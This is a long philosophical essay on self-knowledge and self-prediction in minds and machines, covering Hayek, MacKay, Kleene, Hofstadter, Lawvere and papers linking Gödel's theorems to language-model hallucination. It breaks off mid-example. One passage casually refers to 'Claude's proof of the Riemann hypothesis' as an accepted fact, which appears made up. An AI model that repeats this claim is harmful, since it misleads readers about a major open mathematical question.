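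Hayek's two measures count different things. Three switches have eight possible settings between them, so an apparatus with three switches can respond differently to eight kinds of object, each of which takes three yes-or-no answers to describe. If we count parts, the apparatus is no more complex than the objects. The sorting machine must also handle many objects, whereas a brain that explains itself has only one to describe. The calculator's limit comes from the width of its display. It can perform exactly 250,000,000,000,000,000 additions of two different numbers, and it could show this eighteen-digit figure in two halves, one after the other.

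In 1936, Turing had also described a "universal" machine that can carry out the instructions of any other machine, however complicated, if someone writes them on its tape. Hayek could reply that the tape is part of the apparatus, and that the machine and tape together are more complex than the machine they imitate. But by that reasoning, a person with a notebook or a computer is also a more complex apparatus than the person alone.

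Hayek accepts something close to this. He distinguishes an explanation in detail from what he calls an "explanation of the principle". For example, we know how ocean waves form, but we can't predict the exact shape of a particular one. He thinks that people can explain the principle on which their minds work, and that a more complex brain could explain ours in detail, though not its own. He also allows that people might build a machine that predicts how a brain will act. The limit therefore applies to what a brain can do unaided, and neuroscience could still discover everything about brains with the help of machines.

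Despite this, Hayek calls the idea of a mind explaining itself a logical contradiction. He argues that such a mind would have to act on some knowledge while also knowing what had caused it to have that knowledge. But people sometimes do this, as when someone acts on a fear of dogs and knows that it comes from a childhood bite. A difficulty arises only if the explanation must also cover itself, a problem Hayek took up in an unfinished paper, "Within Systems and About Systems".

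The paper was probably a reply to the philosopher Karl Popper, who had written to Hayek in December 1952 that no causal theory could explain human language. Feser (2013), in *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind*, traces Hayek's view to a regress: one group of mental operations can examine another, but understanding the first group takes a third, and so on. Hayek added that the difficulties people treat as evidence that the mind is not a causal system are exactly those we would run into if it were one. Gödel had made a similar point in his 1951 lecture, about a machine that mistakes its inability to fully understand itself for unlimited power.

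Nobody can finish examining all their thoughts, because each examination is a new thought, but this regress does not show that any particular thought is impossible to examine. Feser objects that Hayek's reply also fails to address Popper's question of how a physical system can refer to anything at all. Puzzles about self-reference arise only in systems that can already refer to things.

*Hayek and the Machines* (Caton, 2025) compares Hayek's limit to the halting problem. The likeness is limited, because on Hayek's account a more complex brain could explain ours, whereas no program, however complex, can determine for every program whether it will stop.

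### Predictions that change what they predict

In 1950 Popper argued that a calculating machine cannot always predict its own future, even in a deterministic world, where the present state and the laws of physics fix everything that happens later. Without the word "always" the claim is false, because a program that prints "This program will print one line and stop", and then stops, has predicted its own future correctly. People sometimes omit the word. *The Open Universe*, a London Review of Books review of one of Popper's later books, calls it reasonable to hold that no calculator can predict its own future.

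Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, applied Popper's idea to human choices and developed it in a 1960 paper in the journal *Mind*. *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, his short version for a Christian magazine, describes an imaginary observer who knows everything about your brain and wants to tell you whether you will choose porridge or prunes for breakfast. The observer calculates the prediction from the present state of your brain, but reading the prediction changes that state, so the calculation no longer applies to you. If the observer allows for the effect of reading it, the prediction may change, which may change its effect, and so on without end. The observer can still predict your choice correctly if you are not told the prediction.

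MacKay concludes that nobody can offer you a prediction of a voluntary choice that stays valid once you have read it. This does not follow, because the observer may be able to find a prediction that comes true even though you read it. With two options, there are four ways in which you might respond:

| If you read "porridge", you choose | If you read "prunes", you choose | Prediction that comes true |
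|---|---|---|
| porridge | porridge | "porridge" |
| prunes | prunes | "prunes" |
| porridge | prunes | either |
| prunes | porridge | none |

Someone who hates prunes is in the first row and will eat porridge whatever the prediction. This person may still have the power to choose prunes, as MacKay would answer, but a power they don't use cannot make the prediction false. The last row, where you always do the opposite of what you are told, is the only one where no prediction the observer could tell you would be true. In 1954, Herbert Simon made a similar point about elections. If the vote share changes smoothly with the share a pollster publishes, at least one forecast will come true after publication.

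The device in the last row is easy to build. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, gives the example of a box with a red light and a green light. The box receives a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. A faster computer would not predict the box any better, because the box always acts after it receives the prediction.

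The predictor can still know what will happen. Suppose it has a rule to print "green" whenever it can find no correct answer. It can then work out that it will print "green" and that the box will flash red, but it can't report this where the box reads its predictions. The box can defy any prediction offered to it, so this power is not enough for freedom, although MacKay took it as the mark of free choice in humans.

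An agent can also defy its own forecasts. Suppose that `forecast` is a program that reads the code of any other program and predicts whether its output will be 0 or 1. We can build an agent that uses it as follows:

```
def act():
    guess = forecast(my_code)
    return 1 - guess
```

The agent outputs 1 if `forecast` returns 0, and 0 if `forecast` returns 1. So `forecast` must either give a wrong answer about this agent or never finish, whatever method it uses. This is Turing's halting problem proof, applied to what a program outputs instead of whether it stops.

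Anyone else can find out what the agent does by running it. The agent could make a correct second forecast by reversing its first, as long as its action did not depend on the second. An agent that reversed its decision after every new forecast would never act. Most people deciding on breakfast are in a much easier position, since deciding to have porridge leads them both to expect it and to have it.

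Ismael identifies a separate obstacle to prediction, which does not depend on anything defying the prediction. Even in a deterministic world, past events determine a future event only if nothing else exists that could interfere. However many facts a predictor inside the universe collects, the laws of physics allow for something else, such as an object approaching from far away, that would change the outcome. In relativity theory, nothing travels faster than light, so some influences on tomorrow's events cannot have reached the predictor today. This limit applies to predictions about anything, including the predictor itself.

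### Observers inside the system they observe

Thomas Breuer showed in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance plays a part.

Suppose, for example, that a system consists of ten switches, and three of them serve as its record of the whole. The ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, but the three have only eight. Each setting of the record is compatible with 128 settings of the whole system, so the record cannot show which is the actual one. Adding switches to the record reduces that number, but it reaches one only when the record includes all ten switches, and then there is no separate observer.

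This version of Hayek's idea is sound because it applies the same measure, the number of possible states, to the observer and to the whole. It also assumes that the rest of the system can vary while the observer stays the same. If the other seven switches always copied the three in the record, the record would determine the state of all ten, but brains and their surroundings are clearly not like that.

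Breuer's result is about knowing the exact state of everything at one moment. It allows the observer to learn any single fact, such as whether the seventh switch is on, by copying it into the record. A second observer outside the system could record all ten switches. The result also allows a system to contain a full account of its own structure, since a machine's plan stays the same while its state changes, and the plan can be much shorter than a list of the machine's states.

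### Programs that contain their own code

A program that prints its own code seems impossible for the same reason as Hayek's self-explaining mind. It would apparently need to contain a copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. But programmers write such programs for fun. Here is one in Python, a common programming language:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

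The first line gives the name `s` to the template between the outer quotation marks. In this template, `%r` marks a gap to fill with quoted text, `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign.

The second line fills the gap in `s` with `s` itself and prints the result. The output begins with `s = ` followed by the whole template in quotation marks, which reproduces the first line of the program. The next line of output is `print(s % s)`, which reproduces the second.

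The regress never starts, because the quoted text is a template with a gap rather than a copy of the whole program. The program uses the template twice, once as the pattern to fill in and once as the text that fills it. The English sentence about "its own quotation" and the diagonal lemma work the same way.

A program can also do calculations with its own code. This one counts the characters in it:

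```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

It prints 50, which is its exact length, including the line break between the two lines.

In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that covers all such cases. Below, the same letter stands for both a program and its code.

**Kleene's recursion theorem.** For every program P that takes two inputs, there is a program e that, on any input y, does what P does on the inputs e and y.

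*Proof.* For any program p with two inputs, let d(p) be the program that, on input y, runs p on the inputs p and y. A machine can construct d(p) from p. Let q be the program that, on inputs x and y, constructs d(x) and then runs P on the inputs d(x) and y. Let e be d(q). On input y, e runs q on the inputs q and y. So q constructs d(q), which is e, and runs P on the inputs e and y. ∎

P can be any task that requires a program's code, such as counting the code's characters, imitating the program's first million steps, or searching for a proof that the program stops. The theorem guarantees that some program performs the task on itself. A program can therefore have a complete description of its own code, and the complexity argument is wrong if it is meant to rule this out. But that description does not allow a program to decide every question about its own behaviour.

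Some questions are still easy to answer, such as whether the program above prints 50 and stops. We can prove that it does, and a suitable program could prove the same about itself. But some programs run any other program they receive as input. Such a program stops exactly when the program it runs does, so no method can determine for every input whether it will stop, even with its complete code.

Kleene's theorem also makes this kind of failure unavoidable. The agent that defies its own forecast must pass its own code to `forecast`, and the theorem guarantees that it can obtain that code.

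The first program prints its code without explaining it, and it understands itself no better than a photocopier does, as a defender of Hayek could point out. But Hayek argued that a full model of a system could not fit inside the system, and this program's code contains everything needed to work out what the program does. A program can even imitate itself step by step on a given input. The regress returns only if the program tries to answer a question by imitating itself answering the same question, because each imitation then starts another and none finishes.

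John von Neumann used the same trick in the late 1940s to design a machine that builds copies of itself. The machine carries a coded description of its own structure. It follows the description to build a new machine, then copies the description and puts the copy in the new machine. Cells use their DNA in much the same two ways. So a machine can make something as complex as itself, though one might expect its products to be simpler.

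People lack the built-in access to their own structure that these programs have. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and nobody could memorize how they are connected. But a computer could store a map of the connections, and people could use it to study their own brains. Experiments on introspection can test how much people can learn about their own workings without such help.

### Hofstadter's strange loops

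Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) did more than any other book to spread the idea that Gödel's theorem is relevant to understanding the self. Hofstadter argues that self-reference makes a mind possible, whereas Hayek and MacKay treat it mainly as a source of limits.

Hofstadter begins by explaining how meaningless symbols acquire meaning. One of his examples is a system with three signs: p, q and the hyphen. Its axioms include --p-q---, and its only rule allows us to add one hyphen just before the q and another at the end. Using the rule twice gives --p---q-----. The signs have no assigned meaning, but if we read p as "plus", q as "equals" and each group of hyphens as a number, this string means that two plus three equals five. Every other string the system produces is also true on this reading. Hofstadter concludes that symbols acquire meaning when the patterns they form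 match patterns in something else.

Gödel numbering also matches arithmetical sentences, in the same way, with the system's own formulas and proofs. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had designed *Principia Mathematica* to keep out self-reference, but Gödel found it there. Hofstadter calls this a *strange loop*, in which moving up or down through the levels of a system unexpectedly leads back to the starting point. He finds others in a canon by Bach that rises in key until it returns to the original key, and in M. C. Escher's drawing of two hands that draw each other.

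In Hofstadter's account, a brain has a lower level of neurons and a higher level of "symbols", patterns of activity that stand for things such as dogs or grandmothers. One symbol stands for the brain's owner. It affects what the person does, which in turn changes the symbol. *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007) argues that the self is this loop. A video camera pointed at a screen showing its own output also forms a loop, but it has no self because it doesn't sort its images into concepts. Hofstadter holds that selves come in degrees, with very little in a mosquito and more in a dog. He also thinks people carry coarse copies of the selves of those they know well, a view he connects with his wife's death.

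The second book also uses Gödel's theorem to explain how thoughts can have effects in a brain where neurons cause everything that happens. Hofstadter argues that examining a system's rules one step at a time would never show us why its Gödel sentence has no proof, but that we see why at once when we understand what the sentence means. Similarly, we explain what people do by their beliefs and desires, without mentioning neurons. However, the proof of the first incompleteness theorem does not depend on what the Gödel sentence means, which weakens the comparison.

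None of this proves that a self is a strange loop. PA has Gödel's kind of self-reference, and a two-line program can print its own code, but nobody thinks either has a self. Hofstadter would agree, and would say they lack perception and a large stock of concepts they can extend. But then a self may depend mostly on these other features, and Gödel's theorem cannot show how much the loop adds.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter recommends applying the limiting theorems to minds as metaphors, and compares the theorems to a fairy tale in which the search for self-knowledge never ends. He also suggests that a system able to represent its own structure well enough can never represent itself totally. Kleene's theorem shows that this claim is false if it is about structure, and the book itself discusses programs that print their own code. The claim would be true of some systems if it meant that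 they can't predict everything they will do.

In *The Limits of Self-Knowledge*, the pseudonymous essayist t1no draws a more cautious analogy with Gödel's second theorem to argue against a strong reading of Descartes, on which a mind can certify all its own ways of knowing by reflection alone. t1no accepts that people can know they are thinking, or that they seem to see a coffee mug, and denies only that they can vouch for their powers of reflection as a whole. This is plausible, but the argument assumes that no mind that represents itself can certify itself completely. Gödel's theorem does not imply this, so the analogy illustrates the conclusion without supporting it.

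### Aaronson's objection from language models

Many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* expected self-reference to be the key to artificial intelligence. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, a blog post of 1 September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he was one of them and argues that they were wrong. AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks with a clear enough standard of success. Aaronson discusses language models, which learn to predict text from an enormous collection of it, and points out that nobody had to build self-reference into the design of the networks, the computers that run them or the training. The models learned to talk about themselves the same way they learned to talk about Pokémon and plate tectonics.

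He allows for two apparent exceptions. Developers often give a model written instructions about its identity and role, but the model does not need them to behave intelligently. A model also receives each word it produces as part of its next input, which Aaronson regards as ordinary feedback. Hofstadter has a similar reason not to count it, since his video camera example shows that feedback alone does not make a loop strange.

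Aaronson compares language models to set theory and electronic computers, whose designers did not have to add self-reference because any system general enough to describe or compute everything else can also describe itself or run on its own code. The most famous uses of self-reference in logic are negative results, such as the proof that no program solves the halting problem. Aaronson thinks the older idea that succeeded is that intelligence is largely prediction, and that predicting data well amounts to finding a short description of it.

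This is a strong argument against the view that engineers would have to design a strange loop before a machine could hold a conversation. It is weaker against Hofstadter, who, as Aaronson acknowledges, never required anyone to design one. Hofstadter's main example is a loop that appeared in *Principia Mathematica* against its authors' wishes, and a loop could likewise develop in a language model during training without anyone intending it. Aaronson responds by asking whether anyone who had not grown up on Hofstadter's book would find this a useful way to think about language models. He leaves open whether self-reference has something to do with consciousness.

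Alexis Hunt, a commenter on the post, objects that the training is not entirely free of self-reference, because developers use models to supervise the training of other models. Hunt calls this a limited kind of "external introspection". It is closer to one student marking another's work than to a mind examining itself, and the supervising model need not represent the model it supervises as itself.

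Anyone who replies that strange loops emerge without being taught needs to say more clearly what would count as one. A model's ability to talk about itself is weak evidence, because the text it learned from is full of people describing themselves and of articles about language models. If every system that can describe itself has a strange loop, then language models have one, but that doesn't explain why they are capable. To support Hofstadter's idea, researchers would need to find a representation of the model inside the model and show that the model relies on it for other tasks. If disabling it made the model worse at chess or chemistry, as well as at answering questions about itself, the loop would help explain the model's abilities, as Hofstadter proposed.

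## The view that the theorems teach nothing about minds

Many logicians doubt that Gödel's theorems hold any lessons about minds, though Lucas, Benacerraf and Hofstadter all drew some. The Swedish logician Torkel Franzén defended this doubt in his book *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005), which examines popular applications of the theorems to religion, physics and the mind. Some people had argued, for example, that the Bible cannot answer every question because Gödel showed that no system is complete. Franzén replied that the theorems are about formal systems containing arithmetic, and the Bible is not one. Raatikainen's survey from the same year, *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, mentions bolder claims, such as the physicist Paul Davies's suggestion that mystical insight might be the only way past the limits that Gödel found.

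Franzén's reply also matters for two more serious conclusions, the anti-mechanist one that no machine matches the mind and the pessimistic one that no mind can fully know itself. Avron holds that a theorem of pure mathematics cannot settle whether either is true without an assumption that connects the mathematics to minds. Feferman, in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, calls it "hubris" to think that mathematics alone can determine what mathematicians can do. The connecting assumption would have to be that minds resemble formal systems in the relevant ways, and there are at least five ways in which they don't.

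### Beliefs are not a list of theorems

The theorems of a formal system include everything that follows from its axioms, and a machine can list them. People, however, don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, although the rules settle the question.

Lucas and Penrose deal with this by idealizing the mind. In a footnote to *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner says that assuming a mind knows every logical truth is already unjustified. He compares joining the debate to entering Kafka's castle, where everyone reasons well from an implausible starting point.

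Feferman lists what the idealization ignores. Every mathematician dies, and humanity will probably die out too, so an infinite set of theorems can only be what people could prove in principle. The idealized mind must also understand statements of unlimited length. Stewart Shapiro compares this to linguists' distinction between a speaker's competence and performance. A grammar of English allows sentences of a million words, though nobody could say one. But linguists can base a grammar on sentences that people use, and we have no comparable evidence about which axioms a mathematician would accept after ten thousand years of thought.

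A mechanist may not want the idealization either. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, points out that a machine of the kind in this debate would look for a proof by generating all possible proofs one after another. Mathematicians instead use rough reasoning, experience and flashes of insight, and check the proof afterwards. A theory of mathematical thinking should explain how they do this. The set of everything they could prove doesn't explain it, since two very different processes can produce the same set.

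This mismatch counts against both conclusions when they are about K, the set of everything the idealized mind can prove, as they are in Lucas's and Benacerraf's arguments. The mismatch does not affect Breuer's result about observers inside the systems they observe, which does not use theorems.

Even people who accept the idealization can conclude little from it. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner, 2018) examines Penrose's second argument in the system DTK, where "true" and "provable" can apply to sentences that contain those words. Penrose's argument is invalid there, and DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's disjunction. Koellner gives reasons to expect the same results under any plausible change to the theory of truth. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends two steps that Koellner rejects by reading their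 formulas as arithmetical. But on that reading, the argument shows only that the mind knows some truth outside arithmetic that the formal system cannot derive.

### Beliefs may be inconsistent

Gödel's theorems apply only to consistent systems, which is why Putnam asked how Lucas could know that a machine was consistent. Experts have a poor record of judging consistency. Raatikainen names six distinguished logicians who seriously proposed theories that turned out to be inconsistent: Frege, Curry, Church, Quine, Rosser and Martin-Löf. Quine ended a 1940 book with a proof of Gödel's theorem for his new system. Rosser then showed that the system was inconsistent. Its Gödel sentence was therefore provable and false, so any reader who thought they had seen that it was true was mistaken.

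Ordinary beliefs are probably inconsistent as well. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every statement in his book but also believes, from experience, that it must contain an error. These beliefs cannot all be true, though each is reasonable. An inconsistent formal system proves every sentence, including 0 = 1, which the author still doesn't believe. People seem to tolerate contradictions because they don't draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs.

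Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, presents a result by Stanisław Krajewski that makes inconsistency a problem for Lucas in particular. If Lucas has a mechanical method that, for any consistent machine, supplies a sentence the machine does not print, then the sentences the method supplies are, taken together, inconsistent.

*Proof.* Suppose they are consistent. The method is mechanical, so some machine M prints exactly the sentences that the method supplies. M is consistent, so the method supplies a sentence that M does not print. But M prints every sentence that the method supplies, which is a contradiction. ∎

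The usual method of constructing Gödel sentences fits this description. It goes wrong because the sentences it produces for inconsistent machines are false. Lucas could avoid this error by answering only when he knows that the machine is consistent, but Koellner pointed out that assuming he can always know this amounts to assuming that the mind is not a machine.

If people are inconsistent, the incompleteness theorems support neither conclusion about them. But inconsistency would do little to help them know themselves. An inconsistent system can prove a sentence that expresses its own consistency, even though that sentence is false, and people who are sure that their beliefs are consistent may likewise be wrong.

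### Beliefs and concepts change

People also give up beliefs. If a machine revises its beliefs by trial and error, the beliefs it settles on need not be the theorems of any formal system. Revision therefore blocks Lucas's argument without showing that people are more than machines. It also weakens the pessimistic conclusion, since what someone cannot prove today may follow from an axiom they accept next year.

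Feferman thinks that formal systems misrepresent mathematics mainly because each has a fixed language. PA has a separate induction axiom for each formula in its language. Nobody learns induction that way. People accept it for any property, including properties they have no words for yet. Feferman calls such a principle an *open-ended scheme*. The rule "from P, and P implies Q, infer Q" is another, because it covers any statements P and Q that people may one day formulate.

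A new word can make an old scheme more powerful. Suppose someone who accepts PA learns the phrase "true sentence of arithmetic", along with Tarski's principles for it. They can then show by induction on the length of proofs that every theorem of PA is true, and so that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove. The induction scheme is the same, but it now applies to a larger language.

By Tarski's theorem, the larger language cannot define truth for itself either, so there is always another word to add. Feferman also points out that mathematicians have long introduced new concepts, and that some do not fit neatly into the language of set theory today. He suggests that finitely many open-ended schemes might govern all mathematical thinking, present and future, while leaving people free to choose which concepts to apply them to. If so, mathematical thought follows rules but is not equivalent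 to any one formal system.

Feferman accepts that his schemes can give wrong results when they are applied to faulty concepts. He gives the example of a "feasible" number, meaning one that someone could actually count up to. Zero is feasible, and if a number is feasible, the next one surely is as well. By induction, every number is feasible, which is absurd.

The freedom also has limits if we ask only what a person is already committed to. Feferman worked out, in three quite different ways, what someone who accepts PA ought to accept as well. Raatikainen reports that all three led to the same theorems of arithmetic. These theorems go far beyond PA and include induction principles well past the ordinal ε₀ in Gentzen's proof. But a single formal system can prove them all, so if that system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true but lies outside these commitments.

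Gödel's theorems do not rule out a mind that follows open-ended schemes, so these schemes block the anti-mechanist conclusion. They only partly block the pessimistic one. If people acquire new concepts by a mechanical process, a machine could list everything they would ever prove in all their successive languages, and the theorems would apply to that list if it were consistent. Feferman's proposal leaves open where new concepts come from. He calls it speculative, and he does not think the mind as a whole is a machine.

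### Most self-knowledge is not arithmetic

Gödel's theorems concern statements about numbers, whereas people who want to know themselves usually want to know why they are angry, whether they would be brave in a fire, or how far to trust their memory. Franzén made this point about a possible "theory of everything" in physics. If such a theory is a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, the theorem guarantees only that it leaves some question of arithmetic open. It could still answer every question about particles and forces. In the same way, a complete psychology might leave out only the solutions of certain equations.

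Benacerraf's conclusion seems closer to ordinary self-knowledge, because it concerns a person who cannot find out which machine they are. Raatikainen reports two remarks that make it less dramatic. John Burgess noted, much as Gödel had, that the result may rule out only a proof of which machine one is from self-evident premises, not discovery by experiment. Saul Kripke noted that finding the program would require distinguishing what one can prove from what one only thinks one can prove. Everyone finds it hard to distinguish knowledge from mere belief, so it isn't surprising that a machine would too.

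This mismatch is a strong objection to the pessimistic conclusion, but it does not affect the anti-mechanist one. If people could prove even one truth of arithmetic that a machine could not, the machine would not match them.

### Finite beings never meet the unbounded case

Con(PA) states that no proof in PA, of any length, ends in a contradiction. If we set a limit, such as a million pages, PA can prove that no proof within the limit ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many to check. Someone who will never read a longer proof has no practical need for the full statement.

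The halting problem also becomes solvable. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ different states, so after 2ⁿ steps, a program that gets no further input has either stopped or begun to repeat itself. A larger computer could count the steps to find out which. But a computer with only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Real people prove only finitely many theorems, and a machine could store those as a list, so the anti-mechanist conclusion does not follow for them. Finiteness also blocks the argument from incompleteness to the pessimistic conclusion, but it leaves open a practical version in which the answer exists and nobody has time to reach it.

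### Diagonal arguments without arithmetic

Most of these objections assume that the limits depend on proof, consistency and arithmetic, but diagonal arguments don't need any of the three. Feferman discusses a version by Penrose, close to an older theorem of Kleene's, that uses only programs. Let A be a program that takes a program q and an input n, and stops only if q runs forever on n. Then there is a program that runs forever on some input, but A never stops when given that program and input.

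*Proof.* Let k be the program that, on input n, runs A on the program n and the input n. If A stopped on k and k, then k would stop on input k, and A's warning would be false. So A does not stop on k and k. But then k runs forever on input k, and A never warns us. ∎

A does not have to use logic or infer anything. The result covers any fixed mechanical source of such warnings that never gives a false one, so it would cover a person who was such a source. But it assumes that there are programs of every length.

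In 1969 the mathematician William Lawvere found a pattern common to the arguments of Cantor, Gödel and Tarski, and this pattern doesn't require the assumption either. Suppose a system contains descriptions and can apply each of them to any of them, including itself. We can write its answers in a table with a row and a column for each description, where the entry in row a and column x is the system's answer when it applies a to x.

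Lawvere's fixed-point theorem applies to a table whose rows include every possible way of giving each column an answer. With such a table, every rule that turns answers into answers leaves at least one answer unchanged.

*Proof.* Take any such rule t. For each column x, take the entry in row x and column x, and apply t to it. This gives an answer for every column, so by assumption it appears as some row a. In column a, the entry of this row is t applied to the entry in row a and column a. But that is the same entry, so t leaves it unchanged. ∎

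If the only answers are "yes" and "no", the rule that swaps them leaves neither unchanged. The assumption must then be false, so no system can represent all the yes-or-no properties of its own descriptions. Here is a system with three descriptions:

| | applied to a | applied to b | applied to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | **yes** | no | yes |
| b | yes | **no** | no |
| c | no | yes | **yes** |

The diagonal is yes, no, yes. Swapping each answer gives no, yes, no, which differs from row a in the first column, from row b in the second and from row c in the third. Counting also shows that some row is missing, since there are eight possible rows and the system has three, but constructing a row from the diagonal also identifies a missing property. The theorem still holds if we consider only computable properties, as long as these include the one built in the proof. Counting can't prove that case,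 because there are as many programs as computable properties.

### What a brain or a network would need

The yes-or-no limit applies to a brain or a trained network only if the system has a definite table. The system must be able to apply its descriptions to one another, and must give one settled answer each time.

A trained language network can meet these conditions. We give it two texts, ask whether the first describes the second, and record the more probable answer, "yes" or "no". If nobody changes the network or the wording of the question, this gives a table for all texts up to some length. Suppose a text has a certain property when the network answers "no" to whether it describes itself. Whatever text we write to describe this property, the network will be wrong about whether that text describes itself.

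Anyone else can get the right answer by reversing the network's answer. If the network reversed its own answer in a second reply, this new procedure would have its own table, which would also be missing a property.

A brain meets the conditions less clearly. We can ask someone whether "short" is a short word, and asking whether "heterological", which means "does not describe itself", is heterological leads to the same contradiction. But people change their minds, and answering one question can change their answer to the next. Nobody knows how to list a person's thoughts as descriptions that apply to one another, so the theorem applies, at best, to a person's answers to a fixed set of questions over a short time.

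The limit also depends on which answers the system can give. If it gives probabilities, reversing an answer turns 70% into 30% but leaves 50% the same. The proof then gives no contradiction, because the system can answer 50%. As with Simon's election forecasts, any rule that changes probabilities smoothly leaves at least one unchanged. The rule "answer 0% if the probability is above half, and 100% otherwise" has a jump, and it brings the contradiction back.

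Lawvere's theorem therefore restores a limit on self-description that holds for finite, inconsistent systems without arithmetic. It does not support Lucas, because it applies to minds and machines alike. It guarantees the pessimist one error for each such table, about a property defined by reversing the system's own answers. Questions about someone's temper or memory do not usually have that form, though some questions about what a person will do come closer if the person is determined to do the opposite of whatever they predict.

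## The view that language models inherit the limits

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call *hallucination*. Since 2024, a series of papers has attributed this fault to the theorems of Gödel, Tarski and Turing. Many of them conclude that hallucination is inevitable or that a model can never check its own reasoning. Their arguments vary widely in what they prove, and some prove nothing about language models.

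### Treating a model as a formal system

The simplest argument that language models inherit Gödel's limits treats a model as a formal system. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey of research on hallucination. They argue that language models, "as complex formal systems", fall under the second incompleteness theorem and so cannot verify the consistency of their own reasoning. But they name no axioms or rules of inference for the model, and without these there is no consistency statement Con(F) for it to prove or fail to prove.

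The survey also uses the first theorem to explain factual errors. It argues that because powerful formal systems are incomplete, a model's output will always include claims that nobody can verify. This gets the theorem backwards. An incomplete system leaves some sentences unproved, but it need not prove any false ones, and PA proves none. Incompleteness would lead us to expect a model to leave some questions unanswered, whereas a model that hallucinates answers questions it should have left unanswered.

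Li and colleagues also argue in the survey that a model that always understood what its users want could decide whether a given Turing machine accepts a given input, which is an undecidable problem. But their procedure answers "yes" whenever the model has understood the user, regardless of what the Turing machine would do, so it doesn't solve that problem.

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argue that models compute only computable functions and therefore share the limits of formal systems. They are right about undecidability, since no model can correctly determine for every program whether it will stop. But incompleteness does not follow from computing only computable functions, since a pocket calculator does the same and is not an incomplete theory of arithmetic.

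Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, claims that no "finite syntactic system", including a language model, can derive a theorem about its own limits, because its rules act on strings of symbols and cannot act on themselves. Gödel numbering removes this obstacle by letting Peano arithmetic (PA) describe its own rules, and PA proves that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove its Gödel sentence. Buono also assumes that because a machine can list all the derivations of such a system, it can decide what the system derives. But a machine can list the theorems of PA too, and if PA is consistent, no machine can decide whether any given sentence is one of them.

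*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) states the missing assumptions. Majumdar considers a series of ever larger AI systems S₁, S₂, S₃, … and gives each Sₙ a formal theory Tₙ as its "reasoning component". He assumes that every Tₙ is consistent, has axioms a machine can recognize, and contains enough arithmetic. Rosser's theorem then implies that there is a sentence Tₙ neither proves nor refutes. Tarski's theorem implies that the language of Tₙ cannot define arithmetical truth, and Löb's theorem implies that Tₙ cannot prove all its own reflection principles.

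All of this is true of the theories, but Majumdar gives no way to extract a theory from a trained network. He also concludes that Sₙ cannot solve the problem that Tₙ leaves undecided. This does not follow, because he assumes only that Sₙ solves every problem Tₙ decides. Sₙ might also answer other problems correctly, even by guessing.

Majumdar's theorem about diminishing returns does not depend on mathematical logic. Suppose each system solves every task that the previous one solved, and we measure capability as the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system solves. This share never falls and never exceeds 100%, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. The theorem puts no limit on when this happens, so the share could first rise from 10% to 99%.

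We could try to supply the missing theory ourselves by deciding which of a model's outputs count as its theorems:

| What counts as a theorem | What we get |
|---|---|
| Every sentence that the model has some chance of producing | A standard network gives every possible next word some probability, so the list contains every sentence and its negation. |
| Every sentence, up to some length, that the model would most probably label "true" | The list is finite, and a machine could compute all of it. It may contain contradictions, and it need not contain what follows from its members. |
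| Every sentence for which the model writes a proof that a checker such as Lean accepts | These are theorems of the checker's system. If that system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is not among them. |

Gödel's theorems limit what the model can do only in the last case, where the limit comes from the checker, as it did with Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary conversation, a model may assert A, assert "if A then B", and deny B a page later. This inconsistency is a reason to distrust the model whether or not Gödel's theorems apply to it.

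### The diagonal argument for inevitable hallucination

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, do not need to treat a model as a formal system. Later papers often cite their theorem as the proof that hallucination cannot be eliminated. It uses these definitions:

- A model is a program that returns an answer to every question. Training it on more examples changes the program.
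- The correct answers are the values of a function f, which can be any function that a program can compute. For each question s, f(s) is the only correct answer.
- A model hallucinates with respect to f if, however many examples of f it has trained on, it still answers some question differently from f.

The proof constructs an f on which every model in a given list hallucinates.

1. Put all the models, at all stages of training, into one list. Model i after j examples can go at position (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j. For example, model 0 before training is at position 0, model 1 before training is at position 1, and model 0 after one example is at position 2.
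2. List all the questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Define f(sₙ) as some answer other than the one that entry n gives to question sₙ.
4. A program can compute f by finding entry n, running it on sₙ and changing the answer. So f is a permitted set of correct answers.
5. Every entry disagrees with f on at least one question, so every model on the list hallucinates.

The models train on examples of f, but the definition of f is not circular if those examples use the first questions on the list. The entry at position n has trained on at most n examples, so f(sₙ) depends only on values of f that we have already defined.

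Suppose the first three questions are sums, and we change each answer by adding one:

| | 3 + 4? | 1 + 1? | 2 × 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 0 | **7** | 2 | 10 |
| Entry 1 | 7 | **2** | 10 |
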